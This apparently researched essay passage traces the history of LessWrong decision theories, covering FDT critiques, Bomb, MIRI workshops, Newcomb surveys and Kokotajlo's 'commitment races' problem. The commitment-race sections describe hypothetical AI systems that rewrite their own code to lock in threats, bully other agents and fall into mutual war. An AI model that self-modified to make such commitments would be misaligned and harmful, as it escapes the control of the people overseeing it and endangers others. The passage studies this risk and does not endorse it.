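| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable | Stay | Stay |
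| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

Under FDT, the victim should still refuse if the blackmailer makes mistakes, provided they are rare enough. Suppose she wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so the victim refuses even while holding a demand that the blackmailer sent by mistake. Above 0.1 per cent, paying is cheaper. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the victim pays, apparently a misprint for 0.11.)

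Blackmailers who make threats whatever they predict have the same effect as blackmailers who predict wrongly, as in the countess's case. Suppose one in 500 starts the program regardless of her prediction, and the rest threaten only victims who would pay. Refusing then costs $2,000 on average, so the FDT victim should pay, and all the blackmailers profit. They would therefore gain as a group if a few of them committed to making threats regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this possibility, because they treat the blackmailer's rule as a fixed part of the problem, not as her choice.

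Yudkowsky and Soares's other examples with several agents involve people who reason alike and want the same result. In one, ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If all ten follow CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to, whereas if all ten follow FDT, everyone votes. Nobody gains by committing first here. Yudkowsky and Soares end by describing credible contracts, alliances and resistance to extortion as problems of reasoning about imperfect predictors, and they expect AI systems to face such problems with one another. But they don't work through any case in which two agents with conflicting aims each choose a policy in response to the other's.

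LessWrong contributors had discussed a case of this kind. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players divide $10 under the rules used earlier for the two AIs, but in whole dollars. Player B can predict A perfectly, and A knows this, so A can demand $9. B will foresee this and do best by demanding $1. The post describes something like a "first mover advantage" for the player who is worse at predicting.

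Dai had also warned of an arms race between AI builders in November 2016, before the FDT paper went online in October 2017. The paper's omission of the problem is therefore poor evidence that people working on these theories had not noticed it. More likely, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to persuade philosophers with familiar single-agent problems, and left out harder ones they had no solution for.

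### Schwarz's referee report

Schwarz refereed a version of the functional decision theory (FDT) paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of changes. Schwarz thought it could have become publishable and pointed out that top philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions, so the rejection by itself is weak evidence against FDT. His reasons are more informative.

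Several objections concern how functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates acts that an agent will not choose. The agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, a reasoner who supposes that it recommends two-boxing could derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Schwarz knew of no good model for reasoning from impossible suppositions.

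Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it needs a rule for working out what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. They regarded the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians can reason sensibly about the consequences of a conjecture that may turn out to be false. That shows people can do this kind of reasoning, but it does not supply the rule FDT needs.

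Schwarz also complained that the paper ignored two similar proposals, Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Referees who know the field can catch such omissions, which is one advantage of academic review over discussion among people who have mostly read each other's posts.

Schwarz's broader disagreement was about how to measure success. Suppose a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin a man. The blackmailer is an excellent but fallible predictor, and the man will never face another threat. Schwarz thought the man should obviously pay. Among people who have received such a threat, those who follow CDT do better than those who follow FDT. FDT looks better only if one also counts people who avoid threats because they are known to refuse. Schwarz accepted that an engineer might care about this when designing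 an agent, but he did not think it made refusing rational.

A commenter replied in 2022 that an FDT agent will pay if the demand is small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz answered that some blackmailers would be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing even $1. Both are right. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent should refuse to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million.

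Schwarz also objected that the environment might punish people for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had excluded such cases as unfair. They claimed only that FDT does best when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on what the agent does in the dilemma, not on the theory it follows. They admitted that they couldn't define fairness precisely. For instance, a game might punish anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent always receives it. Schwarz replied that, without an independent definition of fairness, claiming that FDT wins in all fair problems proves little.

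Schwarz also devised a case in which agents are not directly punished for following FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born. Schwarz concluded that under FDT the man should have children and be miserable, while under CDT he should not have children.

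Some readers objected that the father would have had this reason only if his own existence had depended on the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe his father's choice was the same. In FDT, the graph determines whether the two choices depend on the same output, so nobody can settle this case without a rule for drawing the graph.

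Schwarz preferred to explain the refusal to pay blackmail through an agent's values. A man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than pay can refuse under CDT, and if people know this, he will receive few threats. However, a desire for revenge is itself a kind of commitment, and a blackmailer can have that desire too.

### MacAskill's Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill posted a second critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), on LessWrong on 13 September 2019. He proposed a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the result of each option should choose the one with the best result. He then described a case in which FDT violates this principle.

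An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. It left a note saying that it had predicted the agent would take the right box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never meet another predictor. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box despite the bomb.

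Demski defended this answer by evaluating the choice as it looked before the prediction was made. An agent whose policy is to take the left box almost always finds no bomb there and saves $100. The policy is better on average unless burning to death is as bad as losing more than $10²⁶. Demski compared MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. This defence explains why someone might want to bind themselves in advance to take the left box, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the earlier odds no longer matter once the bomb is in view.

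Another commenter asked what the simulated agent had seen. If it saw no bomb, an agent who does see one knows the predictor has made a mistake, and can take the right box without affecting the prediction. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish person might still take the right box, since the choice makes no difference to them if they are only a simulation. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a possible problem for humans but not for AI systems, since designers don't have to make them selfish.

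### When a process runs the agent's algorithm

MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. Because this predictor would not run anything like the agent's algorithm, an FDT agent would presumably treat the link between its choice and the prediction as mere correlation and take both boxes. A predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thought FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems.

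Demski wasn't sure that one-boxing is right when the prediction is so crude. He imagined that 10 per cent of Scots had grown up with the same fairy tale as the agent, and that the tale influenced how they all chose. If the agent's reasoning had led to a different choice, theirs might have too, but that might not have been enough to change the forecast.

MacAskill's deeper objection was that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and leaves it out whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm if it means "positive", and nothing in the calculators' physical workings determines which it means. If the same is true of an agent and its predictor, FDT gives no definite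 recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

Demski called this a big challenge, but thought that other theories would eventually face it too. For example, if a creature's suffering depends on which computation its brain carries out, there must be a fact about which computation that is. He added that MIRI researchers had intended FDT as an umbrella term, so it was partly vague by design. He also said that UDT has a clearer standard of success, which is the expected utility of a policy according to the agent's own prior.

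He conceded that this standard does not cover games with several players. Two drivers in Chicken can each choose the best policy according to their own prior and still crash. MacAskill had not raised this objection, although the updateless approach can fail by its own standard in such games.

MacAskill suggested keeping CDT and using it to evaluate dispositions as well as acts. It might then be right to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but also right to be a cooperative person. Demski thought this gave up an important argument for FDT: agents following FDT would choose to keep it, while those following CDT or EDT often would not keep theirs.

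### Later academic and online debate

Academic philosophers have also questioned the usual argument for CDT without adopting FDT. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle behind that argument and offer counterexamples to it. They still recommend taking both boxes, but defend this with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. A counterexample to causal dominance, such as the one Levinstein and Soares claim to have found, therefore does not establish FDT by itself.

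Much of the online argument still concerns the same cases. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) reports that almost all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community think its members often make philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. The post also points out that people who accept FDT would be worse off if a government tortured them for it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that one can invent such a government for any theory, which is why defenders of FDT count only fair problems. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that MacAskill's Bomb adds nothing to counterfactual mugging except more extreme outcomes.

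*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) describes the debate as being at an impasse and proposes treating the LessWrong theories as theories of commitment. This could reduce the disagreement about Bomb, because a person can think it wise to commit in advance to taking the left box and still think it irrational to take it without having committed. It would not help two agents who have already committed decide which of them should give way.

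## Records of how the ideas spread: workshops, forums and surveys

At first, a few forum contributors worked on TDT and UDT in their spare time. By 2017, MIRI employed researchers who worked on them as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Attendance lists, forum links and surveys trace this change. They also help explain why the commitment-race problem had no settled name until 2019, ten years after a LessWrong contributor wrote that CDT agents able to precommit would sabotage each other.

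### From LessWrong to a private mailing list

Dai had discussed related questions online for years before LessWrong existed. Timelines Wiki traces his posts from the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography, in 1994 to LessWrong in 2009. In July 2008, he started a thread called "prove your source code" on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and another called "trade or merge?" two days later. He was apparently interested in proofs of an AI's code a year before he argued that an AI could use one to force an unfair bargain, but the titles don't show whether he had already seen that danger.

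Dai created the LessWrong wiki's page on counterfactual mugging on 13 August 2009, the day he posted his theory. The wiki's old entry on UDT explains that an AI able to improve itself must treat its own decisions as part of the world, and that much research on UDT concerns logical uncertainty. The entry does not discuss bargaining between two updateless agents, so a newcomer who relied on it would not have learned that this was a problem.

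The Singularity Institute took up decision theory early. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* reports that 15 LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer working on the institute's projects in a house in Santa Clara, California. This was apparently the 2009 summer project for which Yudkowsky wrote his list of unsolved problems. The current projects mentioned in the call include research on decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organisation, put decision theory in the first of the institute's broad categories of work.

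Yudkowsky presented his model of the baron and the countess at a decision theory workshop held at the institute no later than March 2010. The private mailing list "decision-theory-workshop", active by April, was probably named after this event.

Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem and Dai's UDT2 both circulated on the list before LessWrong readers saw them. Slepnev publicly described UDT2 on 15 September 2013, two days after he and Dai had attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley. These cases show that some ideas reached the public late, but the list's archive is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether members also discussed commitment races there in 2010.

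Most of the early contributors did not work for the institute. Dai was not an employee, and he was interested in decision theory before he had contact with its staff. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a forum discussion from about the end of 2011, one participant pointed out that the LessWrong threads had created a pool of people strongly interested in the subject, some of whom had become the institute's research associates.

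The discussion began with a complaint that almost no academics thought the institute did high-quality research, and that its publications, including the TDT paper, were mostly high-level arguments. A defender replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the decision theory work a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain it to academics. The defender also named recruitment and "policies of secrecy" as the main obstacles. Another participant thought the results so far were tenuous and had mainly clarified what remained to be solved.

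### Introductions for newcomers

By 2012, a newcomer had to search several years of posts and comments to find the theories. *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012) explained where CDT seems to go wrong and briefly introduced the alternatives. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) started with the basics of academic decision theory, then covered Newcomb's problem and TDT. Both served readers who had seen the theories mentioned on the forum and wanted to know why people cared about them.

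MIRI published a research guide on LessWrong on 7 November 2014 for people who wanted to work on its problems, and the guide linked to Dai's 2009 post. Local groups were also studying decision theory, and one of them, MIRIxAtlanta, had announced its second meeting on the subject that August. People could now study UDT to prepare for a research career rather than just come across it on a forum, as Dai's first readers had.

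The later introductions also simplified the history. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explains that UDT and FDT superseded TDT because a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, a problem with one decision-maker. It does not mention that Yudkowsky had also listed bargaining among the problems he could not solve with TDT.

### MIRI's workshops

MIRI (called the Singularity Institute until 2013) lists 27 workshops held between November 2012 and July 2018 in *Research Workshops*, and gives the names and affiliations of the participants for most of them. The first workshop had four participants, including Yudkowsky and Christiano. The second, in April 2013, lasted three weeks and had 12. Its participants improved on earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, and this led to the paper on FairBot and PrudentBot.

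Several people from the early history of UDT attended the September 2013 workshop, including Dai, Drescher, Slepnev and Kenny Easwaran, the philosopher who had described Korff's ideas on his blog in 2007. The group looked for well-posed problems in decision theory, built on the proofs of cooperation between programs, and made some progress on formalising UDT. MIRI's list of workshops shows Dai at only one later workshop, in November 2017, and Drescher and Slepnev at none. Nesov is not on the list.

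In 2015, MIRI held three introductory workshops on "logical decision theory", a general name for theories in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. Four MIRI researchers attended all three, and 19 other people attended one each. The August workshop included Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford, who later wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares. Garrabrant attended the May workshop as a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and was working for MIRI by August 2016. Several other attendees also went on to work for MIRI.

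| Researcher | Affiliation when first listed | Later affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley, November 2012 | OpenAI by November 2017 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | University of Wisconsin, April 2013 | MIRI by May 2015 |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol, April 2013 | MIRI by May 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | Stanford, April 2013 | MIRI by August 2016, independent by November 2017 |
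| Abram Demski | University of Southern California, July 2013 | MIRI by November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | Google, December 2013 | MIRI by May 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | UCLA, May 2015 | MIRI by August 2016 |

The workshops seem to have been a route into MIRI, although an attendance list can't show why MIRI hired someone or whether they would have joined anyway.

MIRI also paid for a conference aimed at academics. *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI* announced a workshop at Newnham College, Cambridge, in May 2015 that emphasized agents that can predict their own decisions while making them. The speakers included the philosophers James Joyce and Alan Hájek and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Stuart Russell. Predicting its own choice can cause difficulties for an agent even when no other agents are involved, as in the Death in Damascus problem, so the subject could appeal to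 academics who had no interest in bargaining between AIs.

Five of MIRI's 27 workshops had decision theory as their main stated subject. None of the 27 descriptions mentions bargaining, threats or commitment. The closest is for a one-day event in June 2016 on "Agent Models and Multi-Agent Dilemmas", about agents that consider their effects on the world and on other agents. MIRI also held four workshops on machine learning and AI safety from August 2016 to April 2017. The workshop descriptions are only a few sentences long, so participants may well have discussed commitment informally or in a session that nobody wrote up.

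### Two forums for researchers

On 4 November 2014, three days before the research guide appeared on LessWrong, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum with a welcome from Fallenstein. The forum gave researchers a public place for technical work that few LessWrong readers could follow. Garrabrant's post on logically updateless agents appeared there in November 2016, and so did Dai's comment warning of an arms race between AI builders.

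Someone who read only LessWrong could easily have missed that comment by Dai, and a researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 might never have seen his remark about unfair bargains in the comments under a 2009 post about Schelling.

The LessWrong team announced a test version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018. The site was for AI alignment research in general, so decision theory now appeared alongside work on other alignment topics. That autumn, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* presented UDT to this wider readership.

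### The Foundational Research Institute

The Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, came to decision theory through its main concern, preventing futures with vast amounts of suffering. Conflict between powerful AI systems was one way such a future might come about, so threats and failed bargains were central to the institute's work. MIRI treated them as one of several open questions about how an ideal agent reasons.

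Caspar Oesterheld, who also wrote *Robust program equilibrium*, worked on decision theory there with Johannes Treutlein. They compiled a comprehensive list of decision theories and collected every poll on Newcomb's problem that they could find. In December 2019, the organisation published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems. The agenda includes a question that Dai had asked in a comment thread, about how AIs with different aims might bargain, and its references link to Dai's 2009 post.

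### Counting links to Dai's post

A stored copy of *Towards a New Decision Theory* ends with a dated list of 97 posts and comments that link to it, apparently all on LessWrong or its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Seventy-eight of them date from before 2020.

| Year | Links to Dai's post |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 11 |
| 2010 | 21 |
| 2011 | 10 |
| 2012 | 14 |
| 2013 | 5 |
| 2014 | 5 |
| 2015 | 0 |
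| 2016 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 4 |

By 2015 the discussion had moved to workshops and to MIRI's own forum, and the links in the table don't measure activity there. MIRI held its three introductory workshops on decision theory that year, and Garrabrant and Dai discussed logically updateless agents in 2016. The fall in links after the 2010 peak therefore doesn't show that interest had died by 2015. The recovery in 2018 is also hard to interpret. Three of that year's seven links predate the Alignment Forum, so the new site cannot have caused them.

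The links vary greatly in importance. Most of the 14 from 2012 are in comments, and three of those are under a single post about whether LessWrong should be more exclusive. A comment that dismisses UDT counts as much as a post that develops it. After Dai published UDT1.1 and others wrote introductions, writers could link to those instead, so a fall in links to the original post need not mean that fewer people accepted the theory. None of the linking titles before 2020 mentions commitment or bargaining, but many of them belong to general discussion threads, so this is weak evidence about what the writers had in mind.

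### What people said they would choose

Surveys on Newcomb's problem come closest to measuring belief directly. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong post from June 2013, compares the forum's 2012 survey with the first PhilPapers survey of philosophers, from 2009. Bourget and Chalmers ran a second PhilPapers survey in 2020. Nearly 1,800 philosophers took part, though not all answered every question. The last column excludes everyone who neither chose nor leaned towards one-boxing or two-boxing.

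| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 90% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 40% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 30% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Nearly 1,800 in the whole survey | About 31% | About 40% | About 44% |

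In a separate poll on LessWrong, most respondents were at least 99 per cent confident in one-boxing, and 77 per cent were at least 80 per cent confident.

The post's writer considered whether better arguments could explain the gap. The writer expected new graduate students to move towards one-boxing if they read about games between programs that can see each other's code, but doubted that this would turn a large two-boxing majority into a nine-to-one majority for one-boxing. Almost every LessWrong post on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. In the comments, one reader attributed the gap to Yudkowsky's forceful advocacy, and another suggested that the forum attracted people who already found his way of thinking natural.

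Non-specialists outside LessWrong also tend to prefer one box. In Nozick's 1974 count, 71 per cent of the *Scientific American* readers who chose an answer were one-boxers. LessWrong's 90 per cent is therefore less unusual than a comparison with specialists suggests, and Yudkowsky's influence may explain only part of it.

Philosophers moved slightly towards one-boxing between the two PhilPapers surveys. This is poor evidence that TDT or UDT had persuaded them, because the second survey covered a wider group of philosophers and fewer of its respondents declined to choose. One-boxers also need not accept either theory. Followers of EDT take one box, and so do people who have never heard of any decision theory and simply want the million. Even a follower of UDT could answer the question without having considered what two updateless agents might do to each other.

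### Why the problem got its name so late

The delay may have occurred because the discussion was private and scattered. Drescher's problem stayed on the mailing list for about a year before it became public, and UDT2 for about two. Drafts on blackmail circulated at two institutes without reaching interested forum readers, and Yudkowsky's ban on Roko's argument removed some public discussion of threats. Dai posted the two clearest warnings seven years apart, in comments on different forums.

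Privacy can explain why particular results came out late, but it is a poor explanation for why nobody gathered the public remarks into one essay for ten years. The warnings were public, as were Yudkowsky's list of unsolved bargaining problems, Nesov's phrase "first-mover problem in TDT" and the comment about a "precommitment race" between the baron and the countess. Decision theory was also more open than some of the institute's other work. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, one participant asked why LessWrong had so little discussion of strategy compared with decision theory. Another replied that almost none of the strategy work was in print, despite "thousands upon thousands of hours of dialogue" with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

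Alternatively, the people involved may have thought the problem secondary. MIRI's workshop descriptions and the wiki entry support this, since both give priority to other questions. The comment counts on Dai's posts are also weak evidence for it. By February 2018, according to Timelines Wiki, his post introducing UDT had 142 comments and "The Absent-Minded Driver", about a puzzle for a single forgetful agent, had 141. "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", from July 2009, had 25, and "A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty", from March 2012, had 45. This evidence is weak because the post introducing UDT1.1, which researchers certainly considered important, had only 38.

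The evidence suggests that "secondary" meant that something else had to come first, rather than that the problem was unimportant. Yudkowsky and the researchers who studied FairBot both listed bargaining as an open problem, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought it trivial. Working out what happens when two updateless agents meet requires knowing how each agent's policy would change if the other's did. That requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody had and which was the subject of MIRI's August 2016 workshop. A researcher could reasonably have put off the two-agent problem until someone solved the easier one.

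Some people also had doubts about working on decision theory at all. Around 2012, one LessWrong contributor said they had mostly stopped because progress seemed to help people building a dangerous AI as much as people building a safe one. Dai also had reservations, and before one of MIRI's workshops a reader asked him whether he worried that attending would make matters worse. From mid-2012, his LessWrong posts were mostly about ethics, strategy and the nature of philosophy. Dai had done the most to describe the problem, so if he was spending less time on decision theory, that alone could have delayed a full account of it.

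The researchers also had chances to discuss the problem in person. Dai posted his warning of an arms race on 6 November 2016. MIRI's next workshop opened five days later with Garrabrant and Demski among the participants, and one of its topics was what happens when agents following one decision theory rewrite themselves to follow another. A year later, Dai, Garrabrant and Demski, the three people Kokotajlo's essay would credit, all attended a weekend workshop in Berkeley whose stated subject was the overlap between MIRI's research and Christiano's.

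## The 2019 essay on commitment races and what participants later said

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher later known for his forecasts of AI progress, named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*, which he posted on the Alignment Forum in August 2019. He thanked Demski and Dai, among others, for helpful conversations. He wanted to describe in general terms a problem that people had already been thinking about, and he called his claims strong, vague and "weakly held". In September 2020 he added that he thought the problem was one of the most important things to think about.

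### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, a word he uses narrowly for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about. If someone threatens such an agent, it considers only what will happen if it gives in or refuses, and ignores the fact that the other party created the choice out of malice.

Kokotajlo called consequentialists both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. In everyday life it usually does. For example, a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that will attract more bullies. Kokotajlo was worried about cases with higher stakes or weaker reputational effects, in which the agent that commits first can largely control what later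 agents do.

Kokotajlo added that this could happen even in repeated games, and cited the folk theorem about their many equilibria. When a reader asked how the theorem showed this, he replied that he hadn't meant that it proved anything. He thought that if both players start out assuming the first player will permanently punish any departure from its preferred arrangement, the first player will get that arrangement.

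"First" here refers to each agent's own subjective timeline, not clock time. As an agent learns about the others, it yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. This is close to Demski's idea of logical time.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making "a bunch of commitments all at once", and argued that consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. He explained in the comments that an agent that becomes updateless will demand concessions from agents it expects to yield, and will itself yield to agents it believes have already committed. An agent that becomes updateless early decides whom to resist while it knows very little. Acausal bargaining adds to the pressure because the agent cannot bluff when others can follow its reasoning and act on it.

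One reader argued that an updateless agent need not rush to make commitments. It can wait until someone threatens it, then do whatever it would have committed to beforehand if it had been as intelligent as it is now. Kokotajlo asked how much of its present knowledge the agent should imagine having had beforehand. It now knows that such threats are common, and if it takes this into account, it may decide to give in. If it leaves out too much of what it has learned, it may make a foolish commitment.

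Another reader pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold so that the opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is much like a commitment. The blindfolded driver has decided to act on prior beliefs, hoping the other driver will notice and adapt, and if both drivers do this, they may still crash.

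Kokotajlo also expected the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people. He replied that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, which no human can do, and could more easily prove that it had done so. He added that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to protect a reputation. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked readers to imagine the result if she had been able to bind herself. These are reasons to expect that AIs would have a stronger incentive to commit than people do, but they don't show how often AIs would clash. Kokotajlo did not claim that disaster was the default outcome.

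He doubted that an AI's intelligence would protect it, because the incentive is to commit before becoming wise enough to foresee the danger. He compared the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if they let the pot grow, but each wants to stop before the other does.

### Two standards of fairness

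Kokotajlo's main example shows how agents that only want to protect themselves could end up at war. Two AIs think about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

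Both solutions are standard ways to divide the gains from an agreement, and both start from what the parties get if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is the division with the highest product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Kokotajlo gave no figures, but a simple case shows the conflict. Let x be A's payoff and y be B's, and suppose their best joint results lie on the curve y = 1 − x². If they fail to agree, both get 0. The Nash solution maximises x(1 − x²), which is highest where 1 − 3x² = 0, so x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same payoff, because the most either could get is 1. Then x = 1 − x², so x ≈ 0.618.

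| Standard | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |

A gets more under Kalai-Smorodinsky (0.618), and B gets more under Nash (0.667). If each insists on that share, they fail to agree, because at most 0.618 remains for B once A has 0.618. Each then gets 0, or less if they also punish each other.

They fight over very little, since A would lose only 0.041 by accepting B's standard and B would lose only 0.049 by accepting A's. If r is the chance that B will insist, insisting is worth at most 0.618(1 − r) to A, while accepting either standard guarantees A at least 0.577. Insisting can therefore be better for A only if r is below about 7 per cent, and the limit for B is almost the same. An AI that knew both standards were in use would have good reason to accept either. Kokotajlo's AIs clash because they committed before considering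 that a reasonable opponent might define fairness differently.

One reader reported having seen something similar among people trying hard to be rational, who had permanently stopped cooperating because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. The reader gave no details, so the comment shows only that the story seemed familiar to one person.

### From 2016 back to 2009

Kokotajlo originally wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, the year Dai warned about an arms race between AI builders. Dai then commented that he had found related discussions going back to 2009. He called them "mostly highly confused" but quoted one sentence that he had forgotten and thought might be relevant. Kokotajlo later added the correction "2009 in fact!" to his text.

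The sentence comes from an exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky about TDT. Another participant copied the time stamp of Yudkowsky's opening comment, 19 August 2009, and dated his own reply 28 August, so this part of the exchange can be dated much more firmly than most forum comments of the period. Yudkowsky also published his summary of TDT on 19 August.

Yudkowsky argued that an agent that moves "logically second" in Chicken is at a disadvantage, because its opponent can throw out the steering wheel and get away with it. Since both players would want to move logically first, he thought neither was likely to do so. He also held that extra computing power can't hurt a rational agent, because the agent can always choose to use less.

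Dai disagreed about the computing power. If a TDT agent decides to use less, its opponents may make the same decision, because their choices are correlated with its own. But it seemed to Dai that an agent has the advantage of moving first if it has little computing power and its opponent knows this. Yudkowsky replied that it would be odd if agents were "competing to be stupider". He thought they would contend over the logical structure of the situation, and that they should respond to offers but not to threats.

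This exchange goes further than the July thread on Schelling, in which being first meant finishing a proof before the other side. Dai and Yudkowsky were now discussing an order of decisions that doesn't depend on when they are made, and an advantage that comes from computing less. In 2016 Dai added a warning that AI builders would act on this advantage and harm one another. Kokotajlo's corrected date is therefore well founded for the main idea, although in 2009 Yudkowsky expected rational agents to avoid such a contest.

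The participants also noted that being logically first is not always an advantage. One pointed out that in war it helps to know what the enemy will do, and Dai added that the same is true in rock-paper-scissors. An agent wants to be logically first only in games like Chicken, where the other side does best by giving way.

In 2019, Dai thought the sentence he had forgotten might offer a solution. If agents' decisions are correlated, an agent that hurries should expect its opponents to hurry too, which makes hurrying less attractive. But he did not like the idea of having to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think before it commits.

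Kokotajlo apparently learned of the 2009 discussions from Dai's comment after he had posted the essay, so the correction does not show that they led to it. Thinking about the problem also began before 2009. One reader recommended Schelling's chapter on bargaining, and another quoted a passage from *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other.

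One of Parfit's islanders turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes it pointless to threaten him. Parfit remarks that the bomber "foolishly" failed to threaten in advance that he would disregard such a change. The outcome depends on who commits first and what he commits to. Later, the bomber forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

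### The response in late 2019

Readers quickly noticed *The Commitment Races problem*. A list of pages that link to it includes 13 posts, comments and other entries dated from 23 August to 23 December 2019. Dai's post introducing UDT had 11 links by the end of 2009, after a similar length of time, but the forums were larger in 2019, so these figures don't show that the essay made a greater impression.

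| Date in 2019 | Where the link appeared |
|---|---|
| 10 September | The Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research |
| 15 September | A comment on MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory |
| 19 October | "Defining Myopia", a post on LessWrong |
| 3 December | MIRI's appeal for donations |
| 14 December | References for the Foundational Research Institute's agenda |
| 23 December | The Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 |

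The last of these organisations ran the Foundational Research Institute at the time. Within five months, both groups that employed researchers to work on these decision theories had linked to the essay in documents about their work. The link under MacAskill's critique appeared two days after he posted it, so someone had already connected the problem to functional decision theory.

The list also includes "The Main Sources of AI Risk?", which dates from March 2019, before the essay. Someone must have added the link later, perhaps in response to a January 2020 comment there that also links to the essay. Another of the 13 entries is a page of short notes that its writer could extend at any time, so its link may be more recent than the page's date.

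### Yudkowsky's partial refusal

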